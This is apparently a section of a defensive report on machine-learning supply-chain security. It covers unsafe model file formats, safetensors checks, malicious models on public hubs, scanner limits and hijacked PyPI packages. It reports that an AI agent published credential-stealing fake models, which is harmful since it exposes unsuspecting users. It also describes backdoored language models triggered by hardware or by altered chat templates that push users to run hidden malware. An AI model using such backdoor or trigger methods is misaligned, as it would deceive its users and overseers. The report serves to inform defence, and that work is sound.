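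CVE-2025-1550 allowed the JSON file to name functions outside Keras, which Keras then ran while loading the model. Version 3.9 restricted the names to trusted modules, mostly Keras's own. The team then found that Keras's own functions were enough for an attack, because a file could use one of them to turn safe_mode off (CVE-2025-9906). A researcher at the security company JFrog independently found a related flaw that allowed a file to download other files (CVE-2025-8747). Keras's developers narrowed the permitted types again and blocked several functions.

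The remaining Keras flaw was easier to exploit. Keras still reads an older format, HDF5, whose Lambda layers can contain any code. If a user loaded an HDF5 file with safe_mode on, Keras silently ignored the setting (CVE-2025-9905). Google's security team declined to fix this and told the researchers that it would no longer treat safe_mode as a security boundary, because "models are code". Keras's own developers disagreed and fixed the flaw in version 3.11.3. An operator should probably follow the Google team's view and use safe_mode only as an extra precaution.

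Skops shows the user a list of the unusual types in a file and loads the file only if the user approves them. Three flaws weakened this protection. In two of them, the names Skops checked differed from the functions it used, so a user could approve a harmless name and Skops would use a different function (CVE-2025-54413 and CVE-2025-54412, both fixed in version 0.12.0). In the third, the feature that generates a model's documentation page silently switched to a pickle-based loader if the file was not a ZIP archive (CVE-2025-54886, fixed in 0.13.0).

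Keras and Skops turn names in a JSON file into calls to Python functions. Although JSON cannot run anything by itself, here it does the same job as pickle's instructions, so the format's safety depends on how well the loader checks the names.

Fixes also take time to reach users. Keras 3.9.0 was the most downloaded version in the three weeks after its release, but the next two, 2.15.0 (1.1 million downloads) and 2.13.1 (900,000), were both from 2023. Automated systems account for many such downloads, so these figures are only a rough guide to what people run.

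### How a "safe" label affects users

The Milan team also surveyed people who work with machine learning, without telling them the study was about security. The 53 respondents who had loaded or shared models looked at short scripts that loaded someone else's model and rated how comfortable they would be running each one.

| Setting in the script | Average comfort, 1 to 10 | Worried about malicious code |
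|---|---|---|
| Keras, safe_mode off | 4.5 | 44 of 53 |
| Keras, safe_mode on | 7.8 | 8 of 53 |
| PyTorch, weights_only off | 5.9 | 28 of 53 |
| PyTorch, weights_only on | 7.0 | 13 of 53 |

Some of the extra comfort is justified, since safe_mode does block the simplest attack. But half of the eight people who still worried with safe_mode on were security specialists, and almost none of the non-specialists were still worried. With either setting off, the file can run any code it contains, yet far fewer people worried about PyTorch's "weights_only=False" than about "safe_mode=False", perhaps because only the second sounds like a warning. The sample is small, and the researchers recruited it through social media and personal contacts, so the exact percentages matter less than the size of the shift.

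### SavedModel, ONNX and GGUF

TensorFlow's SavedModel is a folder that contains the model's graph, its weights and any extra files. *Deep Dive into the Abuse of DL APIs* (2026) calls it inherently more secure than pickle because it holds no Python code. Digregorio and colleagues still list it among the formats that can run arbitrary code by design. The two descriptions are compatible because TensorFlow's operators can do more than arithmetic. Digregorio and colleagues cite earlier research, called TensorAbuse, in which a model used legitimate TensorFlow functions to reach files and send network messages while answering requests. The sandbox that TensorFlow recommends for untrusted models therefore has to stay in place for as long as the model runs. TensorFlow's training checkpoints avoid this problem because they store only weights, but the user has to supply the model's definition.

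ONNX, a format for moving models between frameworks, also stores a graph, but the graph can use only a fixed set of operators. This makes running arbitrary code unlikely, and scikit-learn's documentation calls ONNX the "most secure solution" for saving models. A model can still add operators through external libraries, which a cautious user should refuse to load. The main drawback of ONNX is its limited flexibility. Conversion tools do not support every model, and a converted model can answer requests but is much less suitable for further training. ONNX is therefore a good choice for finished models that convert cleanly, but not for checkpoints.

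GGUF is a format for running language models, often compressed ones on personal computers. *DITTO* groups it with safetensors as a format that holds data in a fixed arrangement and has no place for code. Both keep the description of the tensors separate from the numbers. GGUF's safety depends on the program that reads the file, because a file in a fixed format can still declare a false size. The best-known GGUF reader, llama.cpp, uses C++, where a missing check can corrupt memory, as it can in a TensorFlow operator.

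### Inside a safetensors file

A safetensors file has three parts: 8 bytes that give the length of the header, the header itself in JSON, and the data. Suppose a model has only two tensors. One, named "w", has 2 rows and 3 columns of 16-bit numbers, and the other, named "b", has four 32-bit numbers. The header could be:

```
{"w":{"dtype":"F16","shape":[2,3],"data_offsets":[0,12]},"b":{"dtype":"F32","shape":[4],"data_offsets":[12,28]}}
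```

The offsets give the position of each tensor, counting from the start of the data and excluding the last number. They follow from the shapes:

w: 2 × 3 numbers × 2 bytes = 12 bytes

b: 4 numbers × 4 bytes = 16 bytes

The header happens to be 112 bytes long, so the whole file looks like this:

| Bytes in the file | Content |
|---|---|
| 0 to 8 | The number 112 |
| 8 to 120 | The JSON header |
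| 120 to 132 | The six numbers of w |
| 132 to 148 | The four numbers of b |

The official library writes larger number types first, so it would put b before w, but it can read either order. The file doesn't specify any functions to call. A program can read the short header and then fetch only the tensors it needs, which helps when many GPUs each load a slice of a large model.

The reader still has to treat every number in the header as a possible lie. The source code in docs.rs' *tensor.rs* makes roughly these checks before it hands over any data:

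1. The header is no longer than 100 million bytes, so that a malformed file cannot use up the machine's memory.
2. The header fits inside the file and is valid JSON.
3. The tensors follow each other without gaps or overlaps. Here, w ends at 12 and b starts at 12.
4. Each tensor's shape and number type match the space it takes up, and the multiplication does not overflow.
5. The last tensor ends exactly where the file does. Here, 8 + 112 + 28 = 148.

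If the header gave w the shape 2 by 300 but left its offsets at 0 and 12, a program without the fourth check might try to read 1,200 bytes from a 12-byte space. The format also forbids using the same tensor name twice, because two programs might otherwise load different tensors from the same file.

### The external audit of safetensors

In March 2023 two consultants from Trail of Bits spent a week examining the safetensors library for Hugging Face, EleutherAI and Stability AI. *Safetensors Library Security Assessment* (Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues, 2023) reported ten findings, three of medium severity and none of high severity.

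The most important finding was that the library accepted extra data after the last tensor. An attacker could therefore make one file that was valid in two formats, so that one program loaded a harmless safetensors model and another a backdoored Keras model. The auditors demonstrated the problem with their own report, which was both a PDF and a ZIP archive of example files. The library also did not check for overflow when it calculated tensor sizes. Hugging Face fixed both problems.

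By the end of April, Hugging Face had resolved nine of the ten findings. The tenth was that the library accepts empty tensors, which it must because PyTorch produces them. Some of the resolutions, including the one for repeated tensor names, only changed the documentation, which does not help if another parser ignores the rule. The auditors also recommended adding a signature at the start of each file and eventually replacing JSON, which different parsers handle differently in several details. The format described in docs.rs' *Safetensors* still uses JSON and begins with the header's length instead of a signature. Its rules require the header to start with a curly bracket, but the official parser's check for this is disabled in the source code, so a stricter parser could reject a file that the official one accepts.

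The auditors rated the library weak on arithmetic and on checking its input, but strong on memory safety. It uses Rust, which stops the program when it tries to read outside a tensor's memory, so mistakes that corrupt memory in C++ would usually only cause a crash.

EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* reports that the auditors found no critical flaw leading to arbitrary code execution. That is a fair description of the format and its reader, but the post does not mention that a malicious pickle file could run code through the conversion script in the same repository. The audit is also more than three years old, and the library has since added number types smaller than one byte, which changed the size calculation where the auditors found an overflow. The security company Snyk lists no direct vulnerabilities for the Python package. That is stronger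 evidence of safety for such a small, widely used library than it would be for a large framework, but a new audit would be better evidence.

### What a safe format leaves open

The conversion script can bring pickle back into a system that has abandoned it. To turn an old checkpoint into a safetensors file, a program first has to load the checkpoint, which runs any code inside. The auditors recommended either turning on weights_only in the script or removing the script. Hugging Face instead added a warning and asked the user to confirm. A company that needs to convert old or outside checkpoints should do so with weights_only on, in a sandbox with no network connection and no access to other weights.

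Code can also arrive in a separate file. Safetensors does not store the model's structure, so the loading program has to get it elsewhere. The framework already has the code for common designs, but some models come with their own Python files, which run during loading if the user allows it. Turning on the option to trust such code, as the Kimi K3 guide does, cancels much of the benefit of a safe format. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (2026) focuses on this kind of code. It also cites a figure that only 6.6% of models use safetensors, but *CryptoTensors* (2025) describes the format as the default for many leading models, so the low figure probably reflects the huge number of small and old models on public sites.

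A valid file can also contain harmful weights. The safetensors reader checks how many numbers a file contains but not their values, so it accepts even infinity and "not a number". A model trained to misbehave when it sees a certain phrase has the same structure as a normal one, so no file format can detect it. Digregorio and colleagues also cite research that hid entire malicious programs inside a model's weights without making the model perform worse. Such a program does nothing until other software extracts and runs it, but an attacker could use this method to smuggle code past a company's defences.

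The format does not protect weights from theft either, so *CryptoTensors* adds encryption to it. Encrypting the whole file would also hide the header, so existing tools could no longer read the file or load one tensor at a time.

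## Checking models downloaded from public hubs

Companies that train frontier models also download other people's models to compare with their own, filter training data and study how they work. The largest source is Hugging Face, where anyone can upload files. A malicious file that runs on a researcher's computer gives an attacker a foothold inside the company, perhaps on a network that also reaches its own model weights.

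### How common pickle still is

Loading a pickle file can run code inside it, so the first thing to know about a model is whether it uses that format. Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *PICKLEBALL* that 44.9% of all Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month contained pickle files in March 2025. *DITTO* reports 9.3% for 10,023 similarly popular repositories, all created between July 2025 and June 2026. The difference is mostly due to age, since new models have largely moved to safer formats while many older pickle models remain popular.

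Even among the new repositories, one pickle file had 7.2 million downloads a month, and OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM are among the publishers of such files. Some repositories contain both pickle and the safer safetensors format. Publishers often keep the pickle copy after converting a model to safetensors, and people who fine-tune a model sometimes add a pickle file of training settings. About 1.7 billion of the 2.1 billion monthly downloads of pickle models in March 2025 came from repositories that also offered safetensors, so many of the people downloading these models may never have loaded the pickle file.

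### What researchers have found on the hubs

*I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026) reports the newest broad count of malicious models. Its tool, ModelShield, loads and runs each model and records its requests to the operating system. Among 105,000 models uploaded to Hugging Face between 25 March and 5 May 2026, ModelShield found 41 malicious ones. By 19 August it had checked another 224,164 and found 105 more, bringing the overall rate to roughly one in 2,250. It found none among 40,000 models on two other hubs, ModelScope and Kaggle.

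Ali and Case describe only four of the 146 as real-world malware. Many of the others may be tests or demonstrations. In an older collection of 84 malicious files, 16 only printed text. One of the four posed as a small version of Alibaba's Qwen2 and gave an outsider a command line on the victim's machine. It had 108 downloads in three days, and none of the hub's scanners had flagged it. The real model's weights take up about 300 megabytes, but this file was 10.2 kilobytes. A second collected details of the machine and its user accounts and sent them out. A third started command shells on loading. The last, posing as a Llama model, took credentials from the machine's command history and opened a remote connection.

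Of the first 41 models, 22 acted during loading and 19 acted only when somebody ran the model. A check that stops once the file has loaded would miss those 19.

Models in safer formats can still carry malware. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, reports a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on 26 November 2026. The scan found five malicious GGUF models with 2,428 downloads in total. Two of them contained a Windows remote-control program, placed after the model data in a part of the file that GGUF software does not read. The attackers later changed the models' chat templates, the text patterns that turn a conversation into the model's input, so that the models' replies included a request to run a command that started the hidden program. The safetensors reader would have rejected a file with extra data at the end, but safetensors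 models also have chat templates, stored in a separate file.

That scan looked for tricks specific to GGUF and chat templates, and *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) puts the number of GGUF repositories at 226,310. The scan therefore doesn't show that only five models in 3.27 million are malicious. Hugging Face has since disabled the five models.

Code shipped with the weights can also carry an attack. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes the security company JFrog's findings about fake models that an AI agent published on 24 November. The models' custom Python files were written to steal credentials from anyone who had turned on the option to trust such code. The agent tested the first model on its own machine and leaked its operator's keys. A later model contained no weights, and the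 hub showed no warning for it. Hugging Face disabled 13 repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

### Forbidden functions, permitted functions and PickleBall

Most scanners read a pickle file without loading it and compare the functions it names with a list of forbidden ones. Hugging Face uses one called PickleScan, which also has a list of functions known to be safe. A list of forbidden functions lets most ordinary models through, but it can never be complete, because Python and its libraries contain a great many functions an attacker could misuse.

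A list of permitted functions, such as the one in PyTorch's weights_only loader, has the opposite weakness: it blocks many harmless models. Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 popular repositories that offered models only in pickle format, and 15.4% had at least one file the loader would refuse. Some library developers respond by turning the restriction off in their own code, so a company has good reason to force it on through the environment variable described earlier.

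PickleBall, the tool that Kellas and colleagues built, writes a separate permitted list for each kind of model. It works in two stages:

1. Before anyone loads a model, PickleBall reads the source code of the library that made it. Starting from the model's class (the code that defines that type of object), it follows every type of object that such a model can contain and notes the functions needed to rebuild each one. The result is a list of names the file may import and a much shorter list of functions it may call. For flair, a library for analysing text, the lists have 1,186 and 62 entries.
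2. During loading, a modified pickle reader enforces both lists. If the file imports something that is not permitted, the reader puts an inert placeholder there and raises an error only if something tries to use it. Harmless leftovers, such as a record of training settings, therefore don't stop the model from loading.

Writing the lists took between 9 and 30 seconds per library, and enforcing them typically slowed loading by under 2%.

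The PickleBall team tested its tool on 252 benign models from 16 libraries and 84 malicious ones. Ali and Case later ran other tools on the same files.

| Tool | Method | Benign models flagged or blocked (of 252) | Malicious models missed (of 84) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Forbidden functions | 16 | 9 |
| PickleScan | Mostly forbidden functions | 16 | 5 |
| PyTorch weights_only | Permitted functions | 95 | 0 |
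| PickleBall | Permitted functions for each library | 51 | 0 |
| ModelShield | Runs the model and watches | 0 | 37 |

PickleBall loaded 201 of the benign models, or 79.8%, compared with 62.3% for weights_only, and it blocked every malicious one. All of the improvement came from four libraries whose models weights_only could not load at all. PickleBall still failed on most models from two of these, the YOLO image-recognition libraries, largely because their files refer to the same code by inconsistent names. It needed some manual preparation of the source code for five of the 16 libraries. It offers no protection if the library itself is malicious. An attacker might also do harm by combining permitted functions, although Kellas and colleagues knew of no such attack.

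ModelShield performed better than its 37 misses suggest. In 23 cases the file ran but did nothing harmful, and ModelShield caught five of the other missed files once the researchers installed missing packages. One of the 84 files tested contained no malicious code.

The figures for PickleScan and ModelScan probably overstate how well they detect malicious files. Most of the 84 malicious files were added to the collection because earlier scanners had found them. Of the 41 malicious models that ModelShield found in 2026, PickleScan caught 56% and ModelScan 29%. This comparison favours ModelShield because it leaves out anything ModelShield missed, but it is closer to what a company would encounter today.

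The malicious models in the table got past both scanners but neither of the restricted loaders. A company that has to use pickle should therefore rely on a restricted loader's permitted list to block attacks and use a scanner to learn about them.

### Files that scanners cannot open

Frameworks accept models in many kinds of archive and compressed file. If a scanner cannot unpack one of these, it will miss code inside that the framework then runs. Liu, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Hide and Seek*, found 22 such loading paths in five frameworks and libraries. All four scanners they tested missed 19 of them. The Qwen2 impostor of March 2026 used one of the published paths, apparently the first real attack to do so.

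The repairs were uneven. Protect AI upgraded its scanner, one of those running on Hugging Face. Keras closed one path in version 3.9.0. NVIDIA closed one path in NeMo, its toolkit for building models, but put off closing another for a year, saying "we are currently unable to remediate it without rendering the application unusable". The TorchServe team regarded the path in its software as an intended feature.

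Scanners need security updates of their own. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1788* describes a gap that let malicious files past PickleScan, ModelScan and Hugging Face's online scanner. PickleScan fixed it in version 0.0.27, and fixed another gap, listed by GitLab, in version 1.0.3. A company still running a PickleScan version older than 0.0.27 has both gaps.

### Why most alarms are false

Even an excellent scanner produces mostly false alarms when malicious models are rare. Suppose that a hub holds 2.1 million models, that 0.1% of them are malicious, and that a scanner catches 99% of the malicious ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would flag about 2,100 malicious models and 21,000 harmless ones, so about 91% of its alarms would be false. These rates are invented, and the scanner is better than most real ones.

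Malicious models: 2,100,000 × 0.001 = 2,100

Missed: 2,100 × 0.01 = 21

False alarms: 2,097,900 × 0.01 = 20,979

The scanner catches 2,079 malicious models and raises about 21,000 false alarms, so only 9% of its alarms are real.

Scanners perform worse in practice. Ali and Case ran four scanners on 10,000 Hugging Face models, 565 of which were flagged by at least one scanner. Manual inspection confirmed that eight of those (1.4%) were malicious. ModelShield caught five of the eight. *DITTO* examined the 21 popular pickle files that Hugging Face labelled "unsafe" and found that all 21 were benign. Most were image-recognition models that use a common Python function which also appears in attacks. Users who repeatedly see false warnings are likely to stop reading them.

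A language model can help distinguish malicious files from false alarms. DITTO's scanner works out what each suspicious function in a file would do, without running it, and has a language model judge the result. In a test on 959 benign and 92 malicious models, it caught all the malicious ones and wrongly flagged 0.7% of the benign ones, compared with 28.7% for PickleScan. The results depend heavily on which language model is used. With GPT-4.1 nano, a small, older one, the same system missed 24 of the 92 malicious models.

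False alarms are mainly a problem for the hub. A company that imports 200 models a year would see about two false alarms at the invented rates, and about one a week even at PickleScan's 28.7%, so it can investigate every one. It also has more reason to than the hub does, because an attacker who wants a frontier developer's weights may prepare a model specifically for that developer, and the hub's average malware rate doesn't measure that risk.

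### Behaviour trained into the weights

All of these tools look for code, so none of them can detect a backdoored model, which is one trained to misbehave when its input contains a certain trigger. The harmful behaviour comes only from the billions of calculations the model performs on that input.

Running a model is not a reliable way to check it for a backdoor either. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains that backdoored models behave normally under almost all conditions, so a tester who doesn't know the trigger will rarely hit on it. Microsoft identifies three measurable signs of a backdoor, which may help. It also cites work by Anthropic in which several kinds of safety training failed to remove backdoors, so a company that fine-tunes a downloaded model may not remove a backdoor by doing so.

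In November 2026 the security company CertiK showed that the trigger can be the machine a model runs on rather than anything in the input. *Weight2Shell* (CertiK, 2026) describes a version of Alibaba's Qwen that CertiK trained to demonstrate this and connected to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The model answered a greeting politely on a server with an NVIDIA chip, but on a Mac the same greeting made Codex open the calculator. The weight files on the two machines had matching fingerprints. The machines treat some extremely small numbers differently, and CertiK had trained the model so that this difference determined its behavior.

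The calculator stood in for any command that Codex had permission to run. CertiK demonstrated the method on two machines it chose, which doesn't show that anyone has used it in an attack. But the demonstration undermines a common assumption in security reviews, that a model that passes tests on one machine is safe on another. Some frontier developers run models on several kinds of chip. CertiK advises auditing a model where it will run. A matching fingerprint proves that the file is the one the company approved, but it doesn't show how the model will behave.

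Backdoors are also becoming easier to make. *TrojanMaxxing* (Bagchi, 2026) reports that AI agents planted them in models that process images and text by editing the weights directly, without any training. This matters to developers that filter training data with an outside model, because a backdoored filter could let through the material an attacker wants the new model to learn from. No known check can rule out a backdoor, so the practical defence is to limit what an outside model can affect, by denying it permission to run commands and by comparing a filter's decisions on a sample with those of an unrelated model.

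### A workable intake procedure

A company can put every outside model through the same four steps before anyone uses it on an ordinary machine.

1. Convert it. Download one fixed revision of the repository to a quarantined machine and take the safetensors files if there are any. Otherwise convert the pickle file with weights_only on. If the loader refuses the file, use a policy like PickleBall's or have somebody review the functions it needs, but do not turn the restriction off.
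2. Scan everything in the original download, including the chat template, the configuration and any Python files. Refuse custom code that nobody at the company has read. Check that the file is about as large as the model should be, which alone would have exposed the Qwen2 impostor. Investigate every alarm, and treat a clean result as weak evidence.
3. Load it in isolation, with no internet connection, no credentials and no other weights within reach. Run it on varied inputs as well as loading it, and record what it tries to do. Use the same kind of chip and the same software as in the intended use.
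4. Record the repository, the revision, the fingerprints of the original and converted files, the scanner versions, the test hardware and the person who approved the model. Keep the approved copy on internal storage and have staff load it from there. The attackers behind the GGUF models changed the chat templates days after the first upload, so a name that was safe on Monday may not be safe on Thursday, and Hugging Face itself suffered an intrusion in July 2026. When a hub removes a malicious model, the record lets the company find out within minutes whether it ever loaded that model, and on which machines.

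## Controlling software packages and build systems

A training run uses hundreds of Python packages, and each can run code with the same permissions as the program that holds the weights. Engineers install most of them from PyPI, Python's public package index, where anybody can publish. Developers choose a project's direct dependencies, but those packages rely on others, which rely on others again. Pip, Python's standard installer, fetches all of these transitive dependencies automatically. When Willison used pip to list everything two of his tools needed, the resulting file ran to 519 lines.

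The code in a malicious package usually runs when a program imports the package. It can also run sooner if the package installs a startup file, which Python runs every time it starts, even for programs that never use the package. Three of the 2026 attacks on AI packages used this method.

Attackers have three main ways to replace a trusted package with a malicious one. They can publish a package under a name that a project uses in its own private index, so that the installer fetches the wrong one. They can steal a maintainer's credential for publishing releases. Or they can break into the server that builds the package, so that the project itself publishes the malicious version. In Filippo Valsorda's survey of 18 attacks on open source projects in 2024 and 2025, as summarised by Willison, about ten involved phishing or stolen long-lived credentials, and four involved automated build jobs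 that leaked credentials.

Nobody has reported losing model weights in any of the cases below. This is only mildly reassuring, because most of the malware searched for passwords and keys, which are small enough to send quickly and could later give attackers access to stored weights.

### Name confusion: torchtriton

PyTorch's nightly builds relied on a package called torchtriton, which the project published in its own index. In December 2022 somebody uploaded a malicious package with the same name to PyPI, and pip gave the PyPI version precedence. According to PyTorch (2022), anyone who installed a Linux nightly build through pip between 25 and 30 December received the malicious package, but users of the stable releases did not.

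The malicious program ran only if something imported the triton package, which PyTorch doesn't do by default. It sent out environment variables (where programs often keep passwords), SSH keys and up to 1,000 files from the user's home directory. It skipped files of 99,999 bytes or more, so it could not have taken a large model's weights, but it could have taken the key to the server that stored them. The uploader later denied malicious intent and claimed to have deleted the data, according to Wiz's *PyTorch-nightly torchtriton dependency compromise* (2022).

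PyTorch's team learned of the problem on the afternoon of 30 December. The team renamed the dependency and registered a dummy package on PyPI to prevent a repeat.

### Stolen credentials: LiteLLM, PyTorch Lightning and Mistral

LiteLLM is a popular library for sending requests to many companies' models. Its build process used Trivy, a security scanner that attackers compromised on 19 March 2026, according to Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026). The attackers apparently used Trivy to steal LiteLLM's publishing credentials, and on 24 March they uploaded two malicious versions of the library directly to PyPI. LiteLLM's notice, *Security Update* (Dholakia and Jaffer, 2026), lists the malware's targets as cloud credentials, SSH keys, Kubernetes tokens, database passwords and environment variables.

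Dholakia and Jaffer say the exposure lasted about 40 minutes, but PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) says it lasted 2 hours 32 minutes. PyPI's figure is more plausible. Integrity360's *When Security Scanners Become the Weapon* lists the first upload at 10:39 UTC and the discovery at 11:48, so a 40-minute exposure would have ended before the discovery. PyPI also counted more than 119,000 downloads, which over 40 minutes would be almost 3,000 a minute, compared with LiteLLM's normal rate of about 1,700 a minute.

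The company FutureSearch discovered the attack because a bug in the malware made it start endless copies of itself and crash the machine. Trend Micro's *Your AI Stack Just Handed Over Your Root Keys* rightly calls this luck. The recruiting company Mercor said it was hit by a cyberattack tied to the LiteLLM compromise, according to a TechCrunch report cited in CurrentStack's *When the LLM Gateway Is Compromised* (2026).

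On 30 April attackers published two malicious versions of PyTorch Lightning, a library for organising training code. These also stole credentials. According to NewMaxx's *PyTorch Lightning 2.6.2 / 2.6.3 Compromised on PyPI* (2026), three security companies confirmed the attack that day. Microsoft said it had detected the malware and reported it to the maintainers. Machine Herald (2026), in an AI-written article, puts the exposure at 42 minutes. Sonatype's *PyTorch Lightning Compromised With Two Malicious Package Versions Published* attributes the attack to a compromised publisher account, but the maintainers were still investigating the cause when they last updated their advisory on 12 May. The Python community's database published its entry, OSV's *PYSEC-2026-508* (2026), 60 days after the attack, so a scanner relying on that entry would not have flagged the malicious versions before then.

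In May, a worm called Mini Shai-Hulud reached two frontier developers through TanStack, a JavaScript library. The worm steals credentials and uses them to infect more packages. The security company Aikido raised the alarm about the attack. Mistral (2026) traced its own compromise to one developer's device and found no effect on its infrastructure. A malicious version of Mistral's Python library stayed on PyPI for about three hours and stole credentials from Linux machines that imported it.

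The other developer, OpenAI, reports in *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) that the worm affected two employees' devices and took a limited number of credentials from internal code repositories. Those repositories also held the certificates that prove an app comes from OpenAI, so the company replaced the certificates. It found no evidence that the attackers had reached its production systems or intellectual property. This is OpenAI's own conclusion, though it hired an outside forensics firm. OpenAI had begun imposing a waiting period on new packages but had not yet applied it to those two devices.

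### Compromised build servers: PyTorch, Ultralytics and LiteLLM again

Many projects build and publish their releases on automated servers. These servers need access to publishing credentials, and some also run code that outsiders propose. In January 2024 the security researchers Adnan Khan and John Stawinski published a report showing that an outside contributor could run code on PyTorch's build machines and reach credentials for altering its releases. They had reported the problem privately to Meta and published no malicious release.

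Ultralytics, an image-recognition library, suffered a real attack that December. According to Vumetric's *Ultralytics Supply-Chain Attack* (2024), the attackers used a flaw in its build process that somebody had already reported. Snyk's *Ultralytics AI Pwn Request Supply Chain Attack* (2024) reports that the first malicious version stayed on PyPI for about 12 hours, and that the next release, published three and a half hours after the first was removed, was also malicious and stayed up for an hour. On 7 December the attackers used a stolen PyPI token to publish two more versions directly.

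The malware was conspicuous because it took computing power to mine cryptocurrency rather than stealing data. Google Colab, a service for running Python online, flagged the activity within hours, according to Plushcap's *Ultralytics AI Pwn Request Supply Chain Attack*, a summary of Snyk's post.

After the March attack, LiteLLM rebuilt its release process to use isolated environments and signed records of each build. On 21 October 2026, the new process built, signed and published a malicious version. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces the attack to a master key that the company had accidentally put in a public repository in May. According to *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026), LiteLLM removed the file containing the key at the time but did not revoke the key. The attacker eventually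 obtained GitHub tokens and used them to both submit and approve the malicious release, according to *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack* (Arghire, 2026).

*LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the malicious LiteLLM package was on PyPI for 1 hour 44 minutes and that the matching Docker images stayed available for almost an hour longer. The security company SafeDep had analysed the malware by the next day. The malware stole cloud credentials, passwords saved in browsers and the keys that LiteLLM's users store for paid AI services. Martin cites an estimate of about 49,000 downloads. Within four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon credentials to see which AI models they gave access to. No victim has publicly confirmed a breach.

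The attacks continued in November, when somebody hijacked Microsoft's Agent Framework package (Fadilpašić, 2026, *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked*). Aikido's *Two malicious agent-framework releases hit PyPI in 33 minutes* describes malware that searched for credentials to Microsoft's cloud and GitHub's build service.

### Matching the defences to the cases

A company can adopt the first three defences in this table on its own. The others depend mainly on the package's publisher, though a company can apply them to its own builds.

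| Defence | Would have stopped | Would have missed |
|---|---|---|
| Pinned versions with hashes | LiteLLM in March, for anyone pinned to an older version | Anyone who chose the malicious version when updating |
| Internal mirror | torchtriton | Mistral's package, if the mirror had already copied it |
| Three-day waiting period | Both LiteLLM attacks | torchtriton, in its last two days |
| Short-lived publishing credentials | Probably LiteLLM in March | LiteLLM in October |
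| Build provenance (SLSA) | Mistral's Python package | LiteLLM in October |
| Reproducible builds | The first Ultralytics release | Malicious code in the source itself |

### Pinned versions with hashes

A lock file lists the exact version of every direct and transitive dependency, with a hash (a fingerprint calculated from the package file's contents). The installer rejects any file whose hash differs. A version number alone gives weaker protection, because someone with a stolen publishing credential could once add a new file to an old release. Willison notes that since July 2026 PyPI has refused new files for releases more than 14 days old.

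LiteLLM's official Docker image pinned its dependencies and was not affected by the March attack, but PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of all LiteLLM installs at the time took whatever version was newest. An analysis that Willison cites found 2,337 packages that depended on LiteLLM, 88% of which had no pin that would have excluded the malicious version.

Operators should also pin containers and build tools. In October the Docker tags "latest" and "main-stable" both pointed to malicious LiteLLM images, so an operator should pin an image by its hash. Pinning delays security fixes until somebody updates the lock file, and on a large project that person has many changes to review.

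### An internal mirror

An internal mirror is a company's own store of approved packages, and every machine installs packages only from it. If the mirror holds only PyTorch's torchtriton, the installer can't install another package of the same name by mistake. Training machines also no longer need internet access to install software, so the company can block that access and make it harder for malware to send anything out.

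Somebody has to run the mirror and handle requests for new packages, and researchers have to wait for those packages. The mirror also becomes a target, since an attacker who alters one package there can reach every machine that installs it. Mirror software has flaws too, as a package proxy did in July 2026.

A mirror may also keep a malicious version after PyPI has deleted it, which is why Mistral told its users to check private mirrors and caches. A mirror that automatically copies every new release therefore gives little protection against hijacked packages unless the company adds an approval step or a delay.

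### A waiting period for new releases

An installer can ignore any release younger than a set age. PyPI gives three days as an example, and pip has supported such a setting since version 26.1 in April 2026. None of the malicious releases from 2024 or 2026 whose exposure times appear above stayed available for much more than 12 hours. The torchtriton package was available for up to five days, so a one-week wait would be safer for a company that can tolerate the delay.

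The main drawback of waiting to install new releases is that security fixes are delayed too. A company that waits three days to install a fix gives attackers three more days to use the published flaw. Two common update tools, Dependabot and Renovate, exempt security updates from the wait by default. Any such exemption should depend on a published advisory and not on the release's own description, which an attacker could write.

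If everybody waited to install new releases, fewer users would notice an attack early. This worry is reasonable because the March attack on LiteLLM was discovered when a machine crashed. But security companies examine new releases without waiting for customers to install them, and they quickly identified the attacks on PyTorch Lightning and Mistral. Malware that stays inactive for a week would be harder to catch, whether or not users wait.

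### Short-lived publishing credentials

A PyPI token works until somebody revokes it. PyPI's alternative, Trusted Publishers, gives the build service a temporary credential for each release. Attackers compromised Trivy five days before they published the malicious LiteLLM versions. If they stole the publishing token when they compromised Trivy, a temporary credential would have expired long before they used it.

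The change costs little, but it ties publishing to one of four supported platforms, including GitHub and GitLab. Anyone who controls the project's account there can publish, as the attacker did in October. PyPI recommends that a person approve each release, but LiteLLM's attacker also used stolen tokens to give that approval. Approval by a second person with a hardware key would probably have been harder to fake.

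### Build provenance and reproducible builds

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a standard for recording which source code and build service produced a file. Its first build level requires such a record, and the second requires a hosted build service to sign it. The third also requires the service to isolate builds from one another and prevent them from accessing the signing key. Developers can sign model files in a similar way. A software bill of materials (SBOM), a machine-readable list of components, helps them find every system that contains a bad package.

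Checking provenance would have exposed the malicious Mistral package. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Mistralai package* notes that the project's repository had no tag, commit or release run for that version. PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) reports that signed build records helped investigators work out what had happened in the Ultralytics attack. But LiteLLM had added SLSA records before October, and its malicious release came from the genuine build process. A valid record therefore shows where a package came from but does not show that its contents are safe. The work of using these records falls mostly on the user, who has to check them and decide what to do about packages that have none.

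A build is reproducible if the same source code always produces the same file. An independent party can then rebuild a package and compare it with the published file. This check would have revealed that the first malicious Ultralytics release contained code missing from its repository. Google's OSS Rebuild project does this for popular packages, ignoring harmless differences such as compression. In July 2025, Willison counted 5,028 PyPI packages in the project's records.

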